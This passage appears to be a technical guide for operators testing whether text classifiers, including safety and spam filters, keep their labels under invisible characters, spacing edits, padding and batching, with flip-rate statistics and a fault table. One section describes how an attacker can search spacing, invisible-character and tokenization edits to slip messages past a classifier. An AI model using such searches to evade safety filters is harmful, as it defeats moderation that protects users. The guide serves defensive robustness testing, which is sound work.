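| Batch | The message alone, and with shorter and longer messages |

The intermediate numbers of copies matter because an answer can change at 16 copies and change back at 32, as happened in the experiments with readable padding. Testing every combination in the table would take too many pairs, so the operator can choose combinations at random and make sure each value appears in several hundred pairs.

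The list of invisible characters needs some care. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested how the 235 characters that Unicode classes as control or format characters appear in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found 130 with no visible effect, but warns that some of these may be visible in other programs. The two classes also leave out variation selectors, which choose between visual forms of the character before them.

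In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), adding variation selectors after 30 per cent of the characters made a fine-tuned model lose 54 per cent of its correct answers. It lost 72 per cent with a zero-width space after every character, but only 2.6 per cent with a character that reverses the text direction. A test set with only one kind of invisible character could therefore give a misleading result.

Even ordinary extra text can change a score. In the same study, adding 100 words of neutral text after a message reduced the number of right answers by 17 per cent. The operator can test whether a run of markers has its own effect by comparing it with ordinary, harmless text that produces the same number of tokens.

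Test texts near the length limit should end with the sentence that determines the label, so that truncation would remove it. For spacing edits, Devalla and colleagues change a set percentage of the gaps in each text, which makes short and long messages easier to compare. Someone who reads the language should check a sample of the original and edited texts in pairs, because removing an invisible character can change a Persian word.

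Messages near the threshold need a separate flip rate, because the overall rate depends on how many of them are in the test set. Suppose 10 per cent of them flip, 0.1 per cent of other messages flip, and 2 per cent of live messages are near the threshold. The expected flip rate for live messages with these edits is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.3 per cent. If half the test set came from near the threshold, the raw rate would be about 5 per cent.

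### Variation between identical requests

A service may return slightly different scores for the same text. The operator should measure this variation first, since it could otherwise look like the effect of an edit.

The cause is usually rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078, while starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives a total of exactly 1. In the 32-bit format, fp32, both orders give the same total.

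Serving software can choose a different order of operations for a different batch size. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) separates this variation from variation between runs under identical conditions, which is less common in current language models. Willison (2025) quotes an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which says hosted models give varying answers mainly because server load changes, and batch size changes with it.

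Sending a message repeatedly to an idle server can miss most of the variation in a classifier's outputs. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and got exactly the same outputs whenever they repeated a request under identical conditions. In fp32, changing only the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, the same change moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points.

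An operator could measure how much scores vary without edits by sending 200 unedited messages 20 times each, in batches of different sizes and at quiet and busy times, with any cache turned off. The range for each message is its highest score minus its lowest. An edit that moves a score by less than the typical range may have had no effect. If the largest range is 0.002, ordinary variation is unlikely to change the classification of a message whose score is further than that from the threshold.

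*How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) made a similar check on a model that rates answers. The model's scores were identical in batches of one and eight on a CPU. On a GPU, they differed by at most 0.0016, the size of difference the researchers had already found between CPU and GPU scores.

### Three measures

**Label-flip rate** is the share of tested pairs whose two labels differ. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, counted each label separately because a message could have several. Six kinds of edit flipped 8.7 per cent of the label decisions on average. A cleaning step that replaced look-alike letters and repaired spacing cut this to 3.0 per cent. The operator should also record the direction of each flip, since letting a spam message through does different harm from blocking an honest one.

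**Largest score change** is the biggest difference between the two scores in any pair. It can reveal a problem before any label flips, which matters if customers choose their own thresholds. When Kasa and colleagues changed the padding policy, 18.5 per cent of decisions based on separately fitted thresholds changed, a higher rate than for the predicted labels. The largest change tends to grow with the number of pairs, so only test runs of the same size are comparable. The operator should also record raw values where possible, because they show changes that are hard to see in scores near 0 or 1.

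**Accuracy on untouched text** is the share of unedited, labelled messages that the classifier gets right. The operator should measure it and the rate of false alarms before and after the fix, because a classifier that gives every message the same label would pass the invariance test.

Kasa and colleagues tried a correction for a padding fault on 15 GPT-2 classifiers without retraining them. It removed almost all the label changes, but five of the classifiers began to give every input the same label. The researchers recommend also testing a deliberately vulnerable version to confirm that the test can detect the fault. An operator can keep a copy of the classifier with the old settings for this purpose. If the old copy passes too, the edits may not be reaching the tokenizer.

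### What the number of flips means

Suppose 12 of 1,000 pairs flip. The observed rate is 1.2 per cent, but another 1,000 pairs would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate p̂ estimates, where p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of pairs and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.012 and n = 1,000, this gives about 0.7 to 2.1 per cent.

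If no pairs flip, the underlying flip rate can still be above zero. Its 95 per cent upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of pairs tested, which gives 0.3 per cent for 1,000 pairs. At that limit, a service that receives 100,000 messages with such edits would have about 300 flips. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 pairs without a flip.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Twenty edits of the same message are not, because a message near the threshold may flip under many of them. If 1,000 pairs come from 50 messages, with 20 edits each, and the results within each message have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or 149, independent pairs. If there are no flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is about 2 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Using a different message for each pair avoids the problem.

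An overall rate can also hide a weakness to one kind of edit. If all 12 flips come from 50 pairs with a marker in the middle of the text, the rate for that edit is 24 per cent, with an interval of about 14 to 37 per cent.

The baseline flip rate also has sampling error. If 12 of 1,000 messages flip after the edit and 9 of another 1,000 flip between two identical requests, the edit adds only 0.3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from about −0.6 to 1.2, so the test would not show that the edit had any effect.

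### Why random pairs don't limit an attacker

The flip rate measures how often random edits change the label, but an attacker can keep trying edits until one works. If each of the 20 gaps between words in a message can have one or two spaces, the message has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) versions. Suppose doubled spaces still reach the classifier and one version in 1,000 flips the label. A tester who tried one random version would almost certainly see no flip, but an attacker who tried 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

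An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can use them to search for a change that produces a wrong answer. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes such a search over different ways of splitting the same text into tokens. At each step, the program tries every split that differs slightly from the current one and keeps the one that most favours a wrong answer. It stops when no split improves the result or it reaches a step limit. Someone who can only type text can't choose the split directly, but the same procedure works with spaces and invisible characters.

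For attackers who have the model itself, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes HotFlip as an early way to find promising edits and TextAttack as a reusable program for text attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues say CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems.

The operator can search for edits that change a message's label, using a private copy of the classifier and a fixed limit such as 500 queries per message, and report how many messages had their labels changed. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) first edits the word with the most influence on the label, which is a good way to start the search. If the search fails, a better one might still succeed, but no search can exploit an edit that cleaning removes completely.

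### From symptom to fault

| Symptom | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Text after a marker has no effect | Pooling too early, or a mask that hides the text | Add an abusive sentence after the marker and see whether the score moves |
| Score depends on the rest of the batch | Positions, pooling or number scaling that varies with the batch | Send the message alone, then beside a much longer one |
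| Scores add up to one across the whole batch | Softmax applied to all messages together | Add up the scores for each message |
| Identical single requests give very different scores | Training mode left on, or servers with different versions | Repeat the request on one server |
| Score changes only through the web form | The form alters the text | Compare the exact strings and token numbers on both routes |
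| Score changes only near the length limit | Truncation | Compare token counts before and after the cut |
| No edit changes any score | Constant output, caching, or edits removed too early | Run the vulnerable copy |

One cause of batch faults is counting padding when numbering token positions. In Kasa and colleagues' GPT-2 classifiers, the software put padding on the left and numbered positions from the start of the row. An 8-token message used positions 0 to 7 when processed alone, but 11 to 18 when batched with a 19-token message. Changing the padded length flipped 20.1 per cent of the labels, compared with none for BERT classifiers with padding on the right. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. However, classifiers trained with the old numbering then lost up to 9.88 points of accuracy, so the operator may have to retrain them.

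Converting a model to 8-bit numbers can also let one message affect how another's values are rounded, because some software chooses the conversion scale from the whole batch. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, this flipped 3.65 per cent of labels for a GPT-2 classifier in batches of 256. Fixing the scale in advance removed the effect.

A user's post, *Different sentiments when texts processed in batches vs singles*, gives a clear example of the softmax fault. One message scored 0.999 for a label when processed alone, but 0.571 for the same label in a batch of two. In the batch, the six scores for the two messages added up to one. Dividing the first message's 0.571 by the sum of its own three scores gives 0.999 again.

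Fixing one fault may leave another. The forum thread *Batch Inference* describes a model that dfrank had left in training mode, which can add random variation. Single and batched results still differed after dfrank corrected this.

Operators who use a language model as a classifier sometimes put several messages in the same prompt. The messages can then influence each other's classifications, even if the serving software works correctly. In *Judged in Company* (2026), grading items together changed 12.8 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's decisions, compared with 1.1 per cent for renaming the keys in the prompt. An operator can avoid this influence by using a separate prompt for each message.

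### When to test again

The operator should repeat the tests after any of these changes:

- an upgrade of the model, tokenizer or Unicode library
- a new tokenizer, special token or padding token
- new serving software, hardware, number format or batch settings
- a change to the cleaning program, web form or length limit
- retraining or a new threshold, which also requires new test messages near the threshold

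A library upgrade can expose an existing fault in a classifier. One user reported in *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* that GPT-2's outputs differed between versions 4.39.2 and 4.48.0 of Hugging Face's library, but only at masked positions. The difference wouldn't affect a classifier that ignores those positions, but it could change the score of one that mistakenly pools from them.

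Changing the hardware and number format can also change a classifier's labels. When Kasa and colleagues moved classifiers from fp32 on a GPU to 8-bit numbers on a CPU, about 0.3 per cent of labels changed for BERT with a classification head. For GPT-2 classifiers that compared how probable the text was under each label, 5.6 per cent of labels changed on average and 39 per cent in the worst case.

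An operator who rents a model may not know when it changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers can replace a model without changing its name. Running a small, fixed set of pairs every day can catch this sooner than waiting for a release note.

For each test message, the operator should store the exact text, token IDs, score and software versions. If the token IDs differ after an upgrade, the cause is in the cleaning program or tokenizer. If they match but the scores have moved beyond the baseline, the operator should check the attention mask, positions, pooling and number format, and ask the provider whether the model has changed.
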